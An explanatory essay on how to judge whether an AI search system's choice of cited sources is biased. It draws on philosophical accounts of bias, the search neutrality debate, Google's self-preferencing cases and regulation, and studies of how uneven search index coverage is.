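# What would count as an unbiased choice of sources by an AI

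## What does it mean to call an AI's choice of sources biased?

AI search systems, such as ChatGPT with web search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, are language models that search the web, read some of the results and answer with citations. Each answer cites only a few of the many relevant pages, and critics often call the selection biased.

Someone who calls an AI's choice of sources biased is claiming that the cited sources differ from a reference point, or baseline, and that they should not. The difference between the cited sources and a stated baseline is called source skew, and the term implies no judgement. Bias is a systematic departure from a standard that the selection ought to meet. Skew alone does not show bias, because a list of sources can differ greatly from a baseline it had no duty to match. A list can also match a poor baseline exactly and still be biased.

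### From the web to the citation

Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Economists, trade unions, employers' associations and newspapers have all published web pages on the question. A search engine can return only the pages stored in its index. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knows Of 130 Trillion Pages On The Web* (2016), Google had not indexed all of the 130 trillion pages it knew of. At Google's antitrust trial in 2023, a lawyer suggested that the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020, and the witness answered "maybe". If both numbers are roughly right, Google had indexed about three in every thousand pages it knew of.

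The model has to decide whether to search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that searches rewrites the question as one or more short queries. In the everyday conversations that users donated to the study, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two (Claude) to four (Grok). The wording of a query matters because "minimum wage job losses" and "minimum wage employment effects" may return different pages. Google says its AI Overviews may also split a question into several related searches. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), who run a company that sells measurements of AI search visibility, point out in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that outside observers cannot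 see those searches or hold them fixed.

For each query, the search engine ranks the indexed pages it identifies as relevant, and the model receives only the top results. Amani and colleagues found that the engines behind these systems return few results and strongly favour particular websites. Different AI systems also use different engines. According to AWS's *Web Search* documentation, Amazon's tool uses an index that Amazon builds and maintains. An exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice describes FastSearch, a Google retrieval product that can supply the pages behind answers in the Gemini app.

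The model may then open some results and look for passages inside them. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation lists these as separate actions. Models often consult more pages than they cite, according to the documentation. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) measured this gap in *CITECHOICE* with a GPT-5.4 agent and 129 everyday questions. Each search returned five pages, and the agent gathered a median of 12 different documents per question and cited six. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 14,000 answers from spring 2025 in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* and found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. The number of sources cited varies a lot between products. In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT cited 2.0 distinct pages per answer and Gemini cited 10.1. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the four engines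 averaged between 7.3 and 14.7 sources on questions about politics, health and the environment.

The early steps discard nearly every page, and the last step discards half or more of what remains. A system that discarded nothing would return the whole web, so leaving pages out is not biased in itself, even when the pages are good. Selvam and Ghosh found at least 1,894 pairs of documents in which an automated check judged that both documents supported the same required fact. An answer that needs one citation for that fact can cite either document, and any objection to leaving one out would apply equally to leaving out the other.

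A critic therefore has to identify a pattern in which sources are left out, and preferably the step that produced it. The bias is inherited if it was already in the index or the ranking, and added if the model introduced it when choosing among the pages it received. Readers cannot tell from the citations under an answer which kind of bias is present. On the public products that Mehri and colleagues examined, the visible list omits pages that the system used but did not cite.

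### Four candidate baselines

One proposal uses the indexed web as the baseline, so the cited pages should resemble the relevant pages in the index. Another uses expert consensus, so the sources should reflect the balance of opinion among people who study the question. A third uses proportional representation, so each viewpoint's share of the sources should match its share of some stated population. The last uses the user's informed preferences, meaning what this user would want from the selection if they knew the relevant facts about the sources and the alternatives.

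Some invented numbers show how far these can diverge. Suppose an AI answers a question about the minimum wage by citing ten pages, six of them by writers who believe that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Suppose also that writers with this view wrote 60% of the relevant indexed pages, and that 40% of labour economists and 50% of adults share it. The source skew is then zero against the index, 20 percentage points against the economists and 10 against the public. All three measurements are correct. The skew against informed preferences can't be calculated until someone specifies what the user wants, and a café owner deciding whether to hire may want a different list from a student preparing for a debate.

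### Kelly's account

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly traces the word "bias" to the English game of bowls. Makers weighted one side of each ball, usually with lead, so that it curved instead of rolling straight (excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly). Kelly similarly defines bias in general as a "systematic departure from a [genuine] norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Johnson, 2024, *Varieties of Bias*).

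Both halves of the definition matter. A criminal court aims to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A Public Discourse review of the book explains that a court can miss this aim without being biased, because of faulty evidence or misjudgement. But a judge who assumes that defendants from one racial group are probably guilty misses it systematically, and so is biased.

The requirement that bias be systematic matters in practice for AI sources, because the same question can produce different citations each time. When Mehri and colleagues put each of 100 queries to ChatGPT three times on the same occasion, the websites common to two runs made up, on average, about 30% of all the websites cited in either. A screenshot of one lopsided list is therefore weak evidence of bias, just as four heads in a row are weak evidence that a coin is unfair. The evidence is stronger if the lean persists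 over many repetitions.

Kelly distinguishes two senses of "biased." In what he calls the pejorative sense, a biased judge or news report departs from a norm that it ought to have met, and calling it biased is a criticism. In the other sense, which implies no blame, a bent coin is biased because it departs from the standard of a fair coin, which lands on each side equally often.

In both senses, calling a choice of sources "biased" is incomplete without a standard that the choice departs from. Stafford makes the same point about cognitive psychology in *Good bias*. Researchers could identify errors of judgement only after adopting a standard, which in many of the original studies was the rules of logic or probability. Somebody who complains that seven of an AI's ten sources lean left has assumed that some other number would have been right. If that number is five, they may think the two sides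 should be represented equally, or they may believe that about half of all outlets lean left. Different evidence would answer the complaint in each case.

### Three objections

When a defender in basketball moves sideways into an attacker's path, the foul is on the defender. A referee who misunderstands this rule might always call the foul on the attacker, whichever team the attacker plays for. His calls would depart systematically from the rules, which seems to make him biased under Kelly's definition, but it would be more natural to call him incompetent.

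Kelly acknowledges similar cases, in which a person consistently botches long division or mispronounces a name without being biased. He replies that his account is an explication, a refined concept for theoretical use that may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. He adds that such cases feel different because typical biases break a symmetry, a requirement to treat like cases alike. The referee treats the two teams alike but treats attackers and defenders differently, so a team that depends on driving to the basket could reasonably complain. The objection therefore does not refute the account, but it does show that anyone who alleges bias should specify who or what ought to have been treated alike. For example, an AI search system that always cites outdated versions of pages makes a systematic error without being designed to favour any viewpoint. If the newer evidence on a question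 mostly supports one side, however, the error favours the other.

People once followed the misleading evidence available to them and concluded that the sun circles the earth. They were all wrong in the same direction. It would be odd to call them biased, but Kelly appears committed to doing so because he counts accuracy among the norms. One reply is that accuracy is the goal of good thinking, while the norm is only to follow one's evidence. Kelly could accept this reply and keep his definition of bias, because the disagreement is about which norms are genuine.

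In everyday AI search, a model may receive ten results that all lean one way and cite a faithful selection of them. Its answer then reflects the results it received but may be far from representative of the index, or far from the truth. A bad procedure can also produce a good result. The Public Discourse review gives the example of a pollster who questions a thousand people in one small Californian city that, unknown to him, happens to mirror the whole United States.

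The third objection, about the coin, comes from Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025), which argues that we should be suspicious of the idea that "bias" has a non-critical sense. Kelly relies on that sense to handle apparent counterexamples, and again in a reply to scepticism about the external world, where he concedes that we are biased against the sceptic's hypotheses. Berker contends that distinguishing the two senses solves neither problem. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) resists the conclusion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

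Kelly seems to be right about ordinary usage. Statisticians call estimators biased without meaning it as criticism, and Antony (2022) starts from a dictionary sense in which a bias is just a bent or tendency. But Berker's suspicion is worth heeding in public argument. If an auditor writes "bias" and means only a difference from some reference point, many readers will hear an accusation. Calling the measured difference "source skew" avoids this problem whichever philosopher is right.

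Johnson, by contrast, defines bias without any criticism built in. On her account a bias is whatever settles a choice that the evidence leaves open, such as the visual system's assumption that light comes from above. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of pages that supported the same fact and had one page in each pair rewritten twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists. The structured version received on average half a citation more per answer, although the rewriting also changed some wording, and the effect on whether the page appeared at all was too uncertain to establish. A heading is not evidence about the minimum wage, so a preference for headings is a bias on Johnson's account. On Kelly's account it is a bias only if citation credit ought not to depend on layout, which somebody who finds structured pages easier to check could dispute. Kelly replies to Johnson that many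 standard cases of bias do not involve an open choice. A judge who acquits a friend against overwhelming evidence seems to be one such case.

### Statistical and moral standards

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard. The bias is statistical if the standard is a quantity, such as the true value in a population, and moral if the standard is a moral norm. In the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions show a statistical bias relative to the population. Whether either shows a moral bias can't be determined from the percentages alone, because it depends on how people came to be in those jobs and what the distribution ought to be.

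The two kinds of standard can conflict. Danks and London describe a health care allocation algorithm that its designers deliberately train on data that misrepresent the present population, because accurate data would help preserve an injustice. The designers introduce a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. The designers of a search system would do the same if they deliberately gave extra weight to a region with few indexed pages. Measuring source skew against the index would reveal the extra weight but not whether it was justified.

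Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that "deviation from a standard" is too broad a definition of bias. Any crime would count as a bias, since it deviates from the law, and so would an athlete's failure to make the team. They prefer Kelly's idea of a broken symmetry and ask anyone who alleges bias to state which symmetry is broken and whether breaking it was undesirable in that context. Danks and London make a similar practical demand, writing that claims of bias "require concrete specifications of the relevant standard(s) or norm(s)".

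### Why each side sees bias in the other

The standard for bias can change with a person's role. In one of Kelly's examples, Frieda is sure before the trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime. Similarly, an AI should give a one-sided list to a user who asks for the best arguments in favour of a higher minimum wage, but the same list would be a poor response to a neutral question about whether to raise it.

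Kelly's account also implies that whom we judge to be biased depends on what we already believe about the topic. In the answer in which six of ten sources report job losses, a reader convinced that the losses are negligible will think those six are mistaken, while a reader convinced that they are large will think the other four are. Both may agree that sources should lead a reader to the truth, but they disagree about what the truth is, so each measures bias from a different point. Kelly holds that even equally informed and equally rational people are bound to regard each other as biased if their political views conflict. He uses the same mechanism to explain the "bias blind spot", the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. People who check their own opinions against their own norms usually find that the two agree.

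Bias is still not a matter of taste. If sources ought to track the truth about the minimum wage, at least one of the two readers is wrong about the list. But an auditor can't show which one without answering the question the user asked the AI. The auditor could instead use a baseline that can be counted without knowing that answer, such as the share of indexed pages on each side, but would still have to explain why an AI's sources ought to match it.

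## What did the search neutrality debate settle?

Critics were arguing about how search engines choose sources long before language models began to cite web pages. Some proposed search neutrality, the idea that search engines should treat the sites they rank even-handedly. Supporters and opponents never agreed on a general definition of "even-handedly", but European regulators did enforce a much narrower rule that limits how far a dominant search engine may favour its own services.

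### From access to neutrality

Introna and Nissenbaum (2000), in *Shaping the Web*, warned that search engines systematically exclude some sites, by design or by accident, and give others prominence. Engines at the time relied heavily on backlinks, or links from other pages. Well-known organisations attract links more easily than small ones, so an engine that counts links tends to overrate them. Introna and Nissenbaum feared that "popular, wealthy, and powerful sites" would overwhelm other voices. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, they wanted engines to disclose their ranking rules and developers to build more inclusive ones. They judged engines by the values and ideals they associated with the web, such as openness to many voices, but gave no numerical measure of whether a ranking met them.

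The best-known complaint came from Foundem, a British price-comparison site that Adam and Shivaun Raff started in 2005. On June 26, 2006, Google changed its algorithm and Foundem fell from the top three results to rankings in the 70s, though it still ranked high on Yahoo's and Microsoft's engines. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, concludes that a drop in quality probably didn't cause the fall. But a search consultant who examined the site in August 2009 found that it presented much of its content through frames and scripts that search engines had trouble reading. He thought it was no coincidence that Foundem's rankings recovered after it fixed these problems. Because he examined the site three years after the fall, his findings are better evidence about why the rankings recovered than about why they fell.

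The American law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued for public oversight of search engines in *Federal Search Commission?* (2008). They said engines should not have complete freedom over their rankings, and they wanted a form of disclosure that would not help people manipulate the results. Goldman strongly disagreed, and complained in *Pasquale & Bracha on Regulating Search Engines* that they concentrated on cases where an engine deliberately demotes a particular site by hand. Bracha and Pasquale accepted that engines "must favor some entities and disfavor others", and did not want all sites treated alike.

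The Raffs launched a campaign website, SearchNeutrality.org, in October 2009. They chose the name to benefit from public interest in net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not discriminate among the traffic they carry. In December, Adam Raff wrote in the New York Times that search engines should have no editorial policies except that their results be "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance". Unlike an internet provider, which can carry every packet of data in the order it arrives, a search engine has to put one page first, and Raff's formula made relevance the only basis for choosing it.

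### Grimmelmann's eight meanings

In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann identified eight definitions of search neutrality then in use and argued that none of them would lead to sensible regulation. The Technium's *No Search Neutrality, Please* lists them with his objection to each.

Equality would forbid a search engine from differentiating among websites at all. Grimmelmann answered that people use Google because it differentiates. If thousands of pages mention the minimum wage, an engine that isn't allowed to rank any of them above the others can only list them in random order.

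Objectivity assumes that a query has correct and incorrect results, and requires the engine to return only the correct ones. Grimmelmann objected that people who type the same words often want different things. When Foundem's defenders pointed to its high rank on Yahoo, he replied that one could just as easily call Yahoo's ranking the mistake. Goldman quotes this reply in *Grimmelmann on "Search Neutrality"*. Grimmelmann also thought this definition especially harmful, because a regulator would decide what users could see instead of letting them choose.

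Other advocates wanted search engines not to distort the information landscape, a principle Grimmelmann called "bias". He pointed out that an engine that added nothing of its own would reproduce the biases of the web, which is heavily commercial and full of spam. Some critics instead wanted Google to steer users towards views unlike the users' own. Grimmelmann thought these critics had returned to the principle of objectivity, because they had already decided which results users ought to see.

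The traffic principle would protect sites that depend on visitors from a sudden loss of rank. It fits Foundem's complaint closely. Grimmelmann denied that a site has any right to keep its rank, since a search company can reasonably revise its judgment of what users want. Protecting one site's rank also keeps a possibly better site below it.

Relevance would require engines to satisfy their users as well as possible. Grimmelmann did not object to the goal, but he thought a legal duty would add nothing because engines already compete to meet it. He compared the demand to "telling a boxer to punch harder". Cutts, a Google employee writing in a personal capacity, praised that line in *An interesting essay on search neutrality*. Grimmelmann also thought the duty too vague for regulators to enforce. But the argument from competition depends on users being able to leave, and Raff put Google's share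 of searches at 71% in the United States and 90% in Britain. Grimmelmann himself conceded that features of the market can make switching hard.

Under the self-interest principle, a search engine may not use its rankings to benefit its own business. Grimmelmann criticized this principle less harshly than the others. He agreed that engines might use rankings this way and called it sensible to make them disclose commercial relationships that affect rankings. He objected only that this was ordinary law applied to search and required no special principle of neutrality.

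Transparency would require search engines to publish their algorithms, which competitors could copy and spammers could design pages to exploit. Engines might disclose them only to a regulator, but Grimmelmann doubted that officials could judge what small details of an algorithm would do. A commenter on *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, Grimmelmann's Laboratorium blog post about the essay, suggested publishing algorithms after a delay, when they would be less useful to spammers. That might work, but competitors could still learn from an old algorithm.

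The last principle, which Grimmelmann called "manipulation", would let engines rank sites only by general rules, without promoting or demoting any site individually. He replied that spammers constantly look for loopholes, and that an engine that could not act against a particular site would have to leave a loophole open until it found a general rule to close it.

One reader of Cutts's post objected that Grimmelmann had made the principles easy to refute by taking them one at a time. The objection has some merit, since Raff had asked for comprehensiveness, impartiality and relevance together. But a combined principle needs a rule for conflicts between its parts. Whenever a better page displaces an established one, the change serves the relevance principle but conflicts with the traffic principle.

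### Which objections reach every baseline?

Several of Grimmelmann's objections apply only to a legal duty of neutrality, not to a researcher who counts the sources an AI cites and compares them with a stated baseline. This research doesn't help spammers, require access to the algorithm, or force anyone to change a ranking. It also doesn't depend on regulators, who might be incompetent or captured by companies.

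A company that voluntarily promises to match a baseline would still face part of the spam problem. Suppose an AI company promised to cite each side of the minimum wage debate in proportion to that side's share of indexed pages. An employers' association or a trade union could then increase its side's share of the citations by publishing more pages.

Other objections concern the standard itself, and these apply to critics and auditors as much as to regulators. If a rival's ranking is only another opinion, comparing two AI search systems shows how they differ but not which is biased. If the web is skewed, matching the index reproduces the skew. And if people want different things from the same query, no single list can be right for all of them. This is a problem for the index, expert consensus and proportional representation, because each sets the target regardless of who the user is. It is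 less of a problem for informed preferences, and Grimmelmann's later *Speech Engines* describes search engines as advisers to their users.

Phillips-Brown used the point about subjectivity to argue that neutral search is impossible. By his definition, an engine that aims at relevance is neutral only if no other value plays a role in how it ranks pages. But relevance has several dimensions, including how popular a subject is and how much information a page contains. If someone searches for "hurricane", one page might explain in detail how hurricanes form and describe an obscure storm, while another explains the formation only briefly but covers Hurricane Katrina. To rank them, the engine has to weigh detail against popularity. Relevance doesn't determine how much weight each should get, so the engine has to rely on some other value.

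Phillips-Brown agrees that the searcher's purpose sometimes determines the weightings, but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to do so. He also argues against choosing among the weightings at random, using the example of a newspaper that can interview only one candidate from a field of two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws among the six individuals, a Democrat has a one-in-three chance of being interviewed. If it draws a party first, the chance is one in two, but each Democrat is then twice as likely to be chosen as each Republican. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. An AI that picked sources at random would likewise have to choose between drawing pages and drawing viewpoints.

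The argument assumes that when a concept has several dimensions, two things sometimes can't be compared overall, which some philosophers dispute. It also defines neutrality strictly, so an engine is non-neutral if an outside value breaks even one near-tie. Failing to be neutral in this sense is therefore not much of a criticism, and Phillips-Brown agrees that the inevitable non-neutrality is not concerning in itself.

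He distinguishes two ways an outside value can enter. It can override relevance, as when an engine buries a highly relevant exposé to protect a politician. Engines can avoid doing this, so people can reasonably blame them for it. It can also complement relevance by settling a choice that relevance leaves open, as when a company picks the weighting that needs the least computing power. Some value has to settle such choices, so people can only complain that the company chose the wrong one.

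Relevance may also be the wrong aim. In December 2016 the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page from the neo-Nazi site Stormfront that denied it. The page is relevant to that question, so demoting it for being false would require ranking on truth as well, not "solely on relevance" as Raff proposed. People who argue about whether such a demotion is biased may really disagree about what a search engine is for.

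### Google measured against its rivals

Even without an agreed ideal, researchers could test for one suspicious pattern, a search engine favouring its own services. In *Appendix 1* to a study published in January 2011, Edelman and Lockwood noted that complaints such as Foundem's relied on changes in a site's rank over time. Their study instead compared engines with one another. In August 2010 they searched Google, Yahoo, Bing, Ask and AOL for 32 terms, such as "email", "calendar" and "maps", for which the engines' owners commonly offered services. They left AOL out of the statistical tests because it used Google's results.

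The table shows how many of the 32 searches on each engine had a page belonging to Google or Yahoo as the first result.

| Engine searched | Google page first | Yahoo page first |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 11 | 1 |
| Yahoo | 3 | 11 |
| Bing | 5 | 5 |
| Ask | 6 | 7 |

The odds of a Google page coming first were 11 to 21 on Google and 14 to 82 on the other three engines combined. That is an odds ratio of 3.1, where 1 would mean no difference, and the result was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). Yahoo's ratio for its own pages was 3.3. Over the whole first page of results, Google's ratio was only 1.3, which chance could easily explain.

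These ratios depend on which engines are used for comparison. Yahoo also favoured its own pages, and whenever it ranked one first, a Google page could not take that place. Without Yahoo in the comparison, the counts in the table give Google a ratio of about 2.5.

Edelman and Lockwood found it hard to see why honest rankings would vary with who owned the engine. In Search Engine Land's *Study*, the journalist Danny Sullivan replied that engines use different algorithms and so have different opinions. That explains why rankings differ, but not why the differences so often favoured the owner. A better explanation would be that people who search on Google like Google's other services.

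The researchers tested this with click data. The first result received 72% of clicks on average, so a high click rate for Google Maps at the top of Google's results proves little. For "email", however, Google put its own Gmail first and Yahoo Mail second, yet Gmail received 29% of clicks and Yahoo Mail 54%. This is good evidence about one query, but "email" was the only term on Google with a large gap that lasted through all four weeks of data. Edelman and Lockwood also cited a Google executive, Marissa Mayer, who said in 2007 that the company put its own link first for Google Finance and Google Maps. They concluded that Google intentionally favoured its services and called for outside scrutiny of search algorithms.

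Joshua Wright, a law professor and economist, repeated the 32 searches on three engines. His *Extending & Rebutting Edelman & Lockwood on Search Bias* (2011) found that Bing was consistently more biased than Google, and that neither listed its own content as often as Edelman and Lockwood had suggested. He then compared the engines on other queries. *How Much Search Bias Is There?* (Truth on the Market, 2011) reports that Bing was again more than twice as likely as Google to put its own content first, although the overall gap between the two was smaller than on the original 32.

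Edelman and Lockwood had reported little evidence of bias at Bing. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a result. Their main figures left out "rich results", such as boxes of images, videos or maps, which made up 37.5% of Bing's top results and 6.3% of Google's. In Appendix 4, they counted these results and compared only Google, Yahoo and Bing. Bing's odds ratio for the top three results was then 14.72, against 1.82 for Google. But Google's ratio for the first result was 13.5, up from the original 3.1, so critics of either company could cite the study.

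Wright concluded in *my new empirical study on defining and measuring search bias* (2011) that favouring one's own content was infrequent, and that the original study supported neither a claim of consumer harm nor a call for antitrust action. He was right that a ratio does not measure harm. But an infrequent practice can still matter if it affects valuable searches. A smaller rival's doing the same is only a partial defence, because competition law holds dominant firms to stricter rules.

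In *If Search Neutrality Is the Answer, What's the Question?*, Manne and Wright argued that companies with several products often have efficiency reasons to promote their own. Manne and Wright disclosed a grant from a research centre that had received money from Google. A lobbying group linked to Microsoft supported Foundem.

### How regulators narrowed the question

The US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Google had manipulated its algorithms to harm specialised search sites and promote its own. In January 2013 it voted unanimously to close that part of the inquiry without issuing a complaint. It accepted that some competitors might have suffered, but concluded that Google had changed its algorithms to improve its product.

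The European Commission reached the opposite conclusion about comparison shopping and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had usually shown its own shopping service at or near the top of the page, while its algorithms demoted competing services but not its own. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results.

Google appealed twice and lost, the second time at the EU's Court of Justice on September 10, 2024. The court upheld the decision because of the characteristics of this market and the way Google had discriminated within it. It did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own products.

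The EU's Digital Markets Act turned the idea into a rule that applies in advance. Companies the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" may not rank their own services more favourably than similar services from others, and must apply fair and non-discriminatory conditions to the ranking. The Commission designated Google Search in 2023. In March 2025 it told Alphabet, Google's parent company, that its preliminary view was that Google still favoured its own services, such as shopping and hotel booking.

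The Act defines ranking broadly enough to include a single result, whatever technology presents it. That definition could plausibly cover the links in Google's AI Overviews, but it would not cover a chatbot from a company whose service the Commission had not designated. In December 2025 the Commission opened a separate antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for its AI answers, which is mainly about the terms of that use.

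Britain has gone further in bringing AI answers under its search regulation. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to impose rules of conduct. The decision covered AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, but not the separate Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, including in those AI features, to demonstrate that it does so, and to give businesses an effective way to complain.

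This proposal is wider than a ban on self-preferencing, because a business could object to its rank even if Google owned nothing that competed with it. That raises Grimmelmann's question again about who decides which ranking is right. Requiring Google to explain its rankings and handle complaints avoids some of this difficulty, since a regulator can check whether Google follows its own stated rules without deciding which site should come first.

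Regulators have continued to open cases about Google's power. In April 2026, Brazil's competition tribunal saw a need to investigate "possible exploitative abuse of a dominant position" in a case about Google and news (quoted in Cooper, 2026, *Case For Neutral Web Index*).

### Can a narrow rule work without a full baseline?

The Google Shopping case suggests that a regulator can detect bias in a search engine without knowing which result is best. The Commission could use internal evidence about the algorithms to check whether Google applied the same rules to its own comparison site as to its competitors. This test resembles Kelly's idea of a broken symmetry. If changing only the owner of a service would change its rank, the engine has treated like cases differently.

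The rule still needs some judgement about which cases are alike. Google argued that its shopping results improved its search page, while the Commission compared them with other companies' comparison services. That dispute lasted from 2010, when the Commission opened its investigation, until 2024.

Airline reservation systems once listed their owners' flights ahead of cheaper or more direct ones. US rules later prohibited the systems from considering which airline operated a flight when ranking it. Edelman and Lockwood saw these rules as a precedent for search, though they admitted that web rankings depend on many more factors. Manne and Wright argue that the airline rules failed. A narrow rule may be clear enough to enforce and still bring consumers little benefit.

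A similar rule for AI search systems could require that a company's ownership of a source, or its payments to a publisher, not affect which pages the model cites. An auditor might test this by giving the model pairs of equally useful pages, with one page in each pair from a commercial partner. But an AI could obey the rule while citing ten pages that all say the minimum wage destroys jobs, as long as it had no commercial interest in them. Extending the rule to viewpoints would mean deciding when two pages that disagree about the minimum wage are like cases. Someone who thinks they are alike because economists are divided is using a different baseline from someone who thinks so because the public is divided.

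## Is the web as indexed a neutral starting point?

An auditor can compare an AI's citations on the minimum wage with the relevant pages in the index without deciding who is right. The main attraction of this baseline is that two auditors who disagree about the minimum wage could still agree on how many of those pages report job losses.

The index also helps show which step introduced a skew. For example, if 60% of the relevant indexed pages report job losses, as do 70% of the pages the search engine returned and 90% of the pages the model cited, then the ranking added 10 percentage points and the model another 20. A critic who compared the citations only with a survey of economists would get a single number that combined the effects of the index, the ranking and the model.

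Counting the pages takes judgement, because someone has to decide which pages are relevant and which view each supports. A page on the history of the minimum wage may support neither view. Outsiders can't inspect a commercial index directly, so they estimate its contents by sending queries and studying the results. Hirate, Yoshida and Yamana (2007) warn in *Recent Researches in Ranking Bias of Modern Search Engines* that the accuracy of these estimates depends on the sampling method.

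Each search engine also has its own index. Hirate and colleagues report a 2006 estimate that, of the English pages in Yahoo's index, Google had indexed 44% and MSN 22%. An AI's citations could therefore match one company's index and differ widely from another's.

### What shapes an index

Crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for search engines, find new pages mainly by following links from pages they have already visited. A page that nobody links to may never enter the index. Thelwall (2000), in *Web impact factors and search engine coverage*, pointed out that the indexed part of the web is therefore "not determined randomly", and found that coverage of national domains was extremely uneven.

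In *Search Engine Coverage Bias*, Vaughan and Thelwall (2004) looked for the cause. They sampled 521 commercial websites from four places, crawled each one themselves, and compared the results with what three search engines had indexed. The table shows the percentage of sites each engine covered.

| Engine | United States | China | Taiwan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87% | 70% | 75% | 56% |
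| AllTheWeb | 83% | 61% | 75% | 50% |
| AltaVista | 80% | 52% | 4% | 41% |

The gap was even wider for individual pages. Across the three engines, the median share of a site's pages in the index was 89% for American sites, 22% for Chinese sites, 3% for Taiwanese sites and 0% for Singaporean sites.

Language did not explain the pattern, because the Singaporean sites were in English and mostly had worse coverage than the Chinese-language ones. Links from other sites explained more of it. Their number correlated with coverage at 0.6 for AllTheWeb and 0.47 for AltaVista, and the American advantage disappeared when Vaughan and Thelwall divided each site's coverage by its number of links. American companies had gone online earlier, and websites tend to link to others in the same country. An engine that had already indexed many American sites would therefore find new American sites sooner.

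These percentages are more than twenty years old, and two of the three engines have closed. The sample also included only domain names of up to four letters, which probably belonged to older sites. But the same mechanism could tilt an index toward American pages even if the search company had no national preference. Thelwall and Vaughan found that coverage also differed greatly between countries in the Internet Archive, which tries to save the whole web without judging which pages deserve it.

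Search engines may in turn affect which pages attract links. Hirate and colleagues describe a study that crawled 154 sites twice, seven months apart, and found that the pages with the most links at the start gained the most. In a mathematical model by the same researchers, a new page took about 60 times longer to become popular if people found pages only through search engines than if they browsed at random. Fortunato and colleagues later compared the search-only and random-browsing models with real traffic and found that the traffic was closer to random browsing, so the effect may be much weaker than the search-only model suggests. But to the extent that it exists, an auditor who compares today's ranking with today's index is using a baseline that earlier rankings helped to create.

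Duplicates can change the share of pages that report a finding without adding any evidence. If 60 of 100 pages about the minimum wage report job losses, and 50 other websites then republish one article that found no losses, the share reporting losses falls from 60% to 40%. An auditor can remove exact copies, but it is less clear how to count 50 newspapers that each rewrote the same press release.

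Language models make such variations easy to produce. *Synthetic Sources?* found that about 16% of the cited pages it could retrieve appeared to be AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true figure is probably higher, since the detector missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. These are percentages of citations, so they don't measure how much of any index is AI-generated. But as the work needed to produce a page falls towards zero, the number of pages expressing a view becomes weaker evidence of how many people hold it or how much research supports it.

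### Publishers who keep crawlers out

A website can use a robots.txt file to ask particular crawlers to stay away. *Synthetic Sources?* cites a 2025 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, which reported that reputable news sites disallowed AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites did. If the crawlers obey, an index built from what they collect will contain a smaller share of reputable news than the web does. Comparing an AI's citations with that index would not reveal the shortfall, because the index is missing the same outlets.

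*Synthetic Sources?* also found few news outlets among the 25 domains that the four AI systems cited most. Government sites received 33% of the citations in that group and Wikipedia 15%. Blocking might have contributed to the low number of news outlets, but many of the questions concerned health or the environment, where official sites are an obvious choice. A block doesn't necessarily remove an outlet from AI answers. OpenAI, for example, uses separate crawlers for training and for search, so a publisher can block one and allow the other. An AI may also find an article through another company's search engine.

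News Corp and Axel Springer have licensed articles to OpenAI, while The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission. Which newspapers an AI can draw on therefore depends partly on contracts. A publisher that refuses access can hardly complain that the AI treats it unfairly, but readers still get a narrower range of sources. Whether readers have a complaint depends on whether the standard for choosing sources is meant to protect them or publishers.

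### Pooling many engines

If every index has its own gaps, an auditor might combine the results of several engines, as Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi proposed in *Bias on the Web* (2002). They argued that measuring bias requires a norm for how often or how prominently each item should appear, and they used the pooled results of many engines as that norm. If one engine's results for refrigerators omit brands that other engines include, the omission is a sign of bias. In *Measuring search engine bias* (2005), they describe the pool as an approximation of an "ideal or fair distribution".

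Hirate and colleagues give the formula as one minus the cosine similarity between an engine's results and the pool:

B(E) = 1 − (s · p) / (|s| |p|)

Here *s* has a 1 for each page engine E returned and a 0 for each page it did not, and *p* counts how many engines returned each page. The score is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and rises towards 1 as the engine's results become less typical.

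In their example, engine 1 returns pages 1, 2 and 3, engine 2 returns pages 3, 4 and 5, and engine 3 returns pages 1, 3 and 4. The pool is then (2, 1, 3, 2, 1), because two engines returned page 1, one returned page 2, and so on. Engine 1's results are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), so s · p is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. Dividing 6 by the product of the two vectors' lengths, √3 and √19, gives a similarity of 0.795, and subtracting that from 1 gives a bias of 0.205. Engine 2 also scores 0.205. Engine 3 scores 0.073, because at least one other engine also returned each of its pages.

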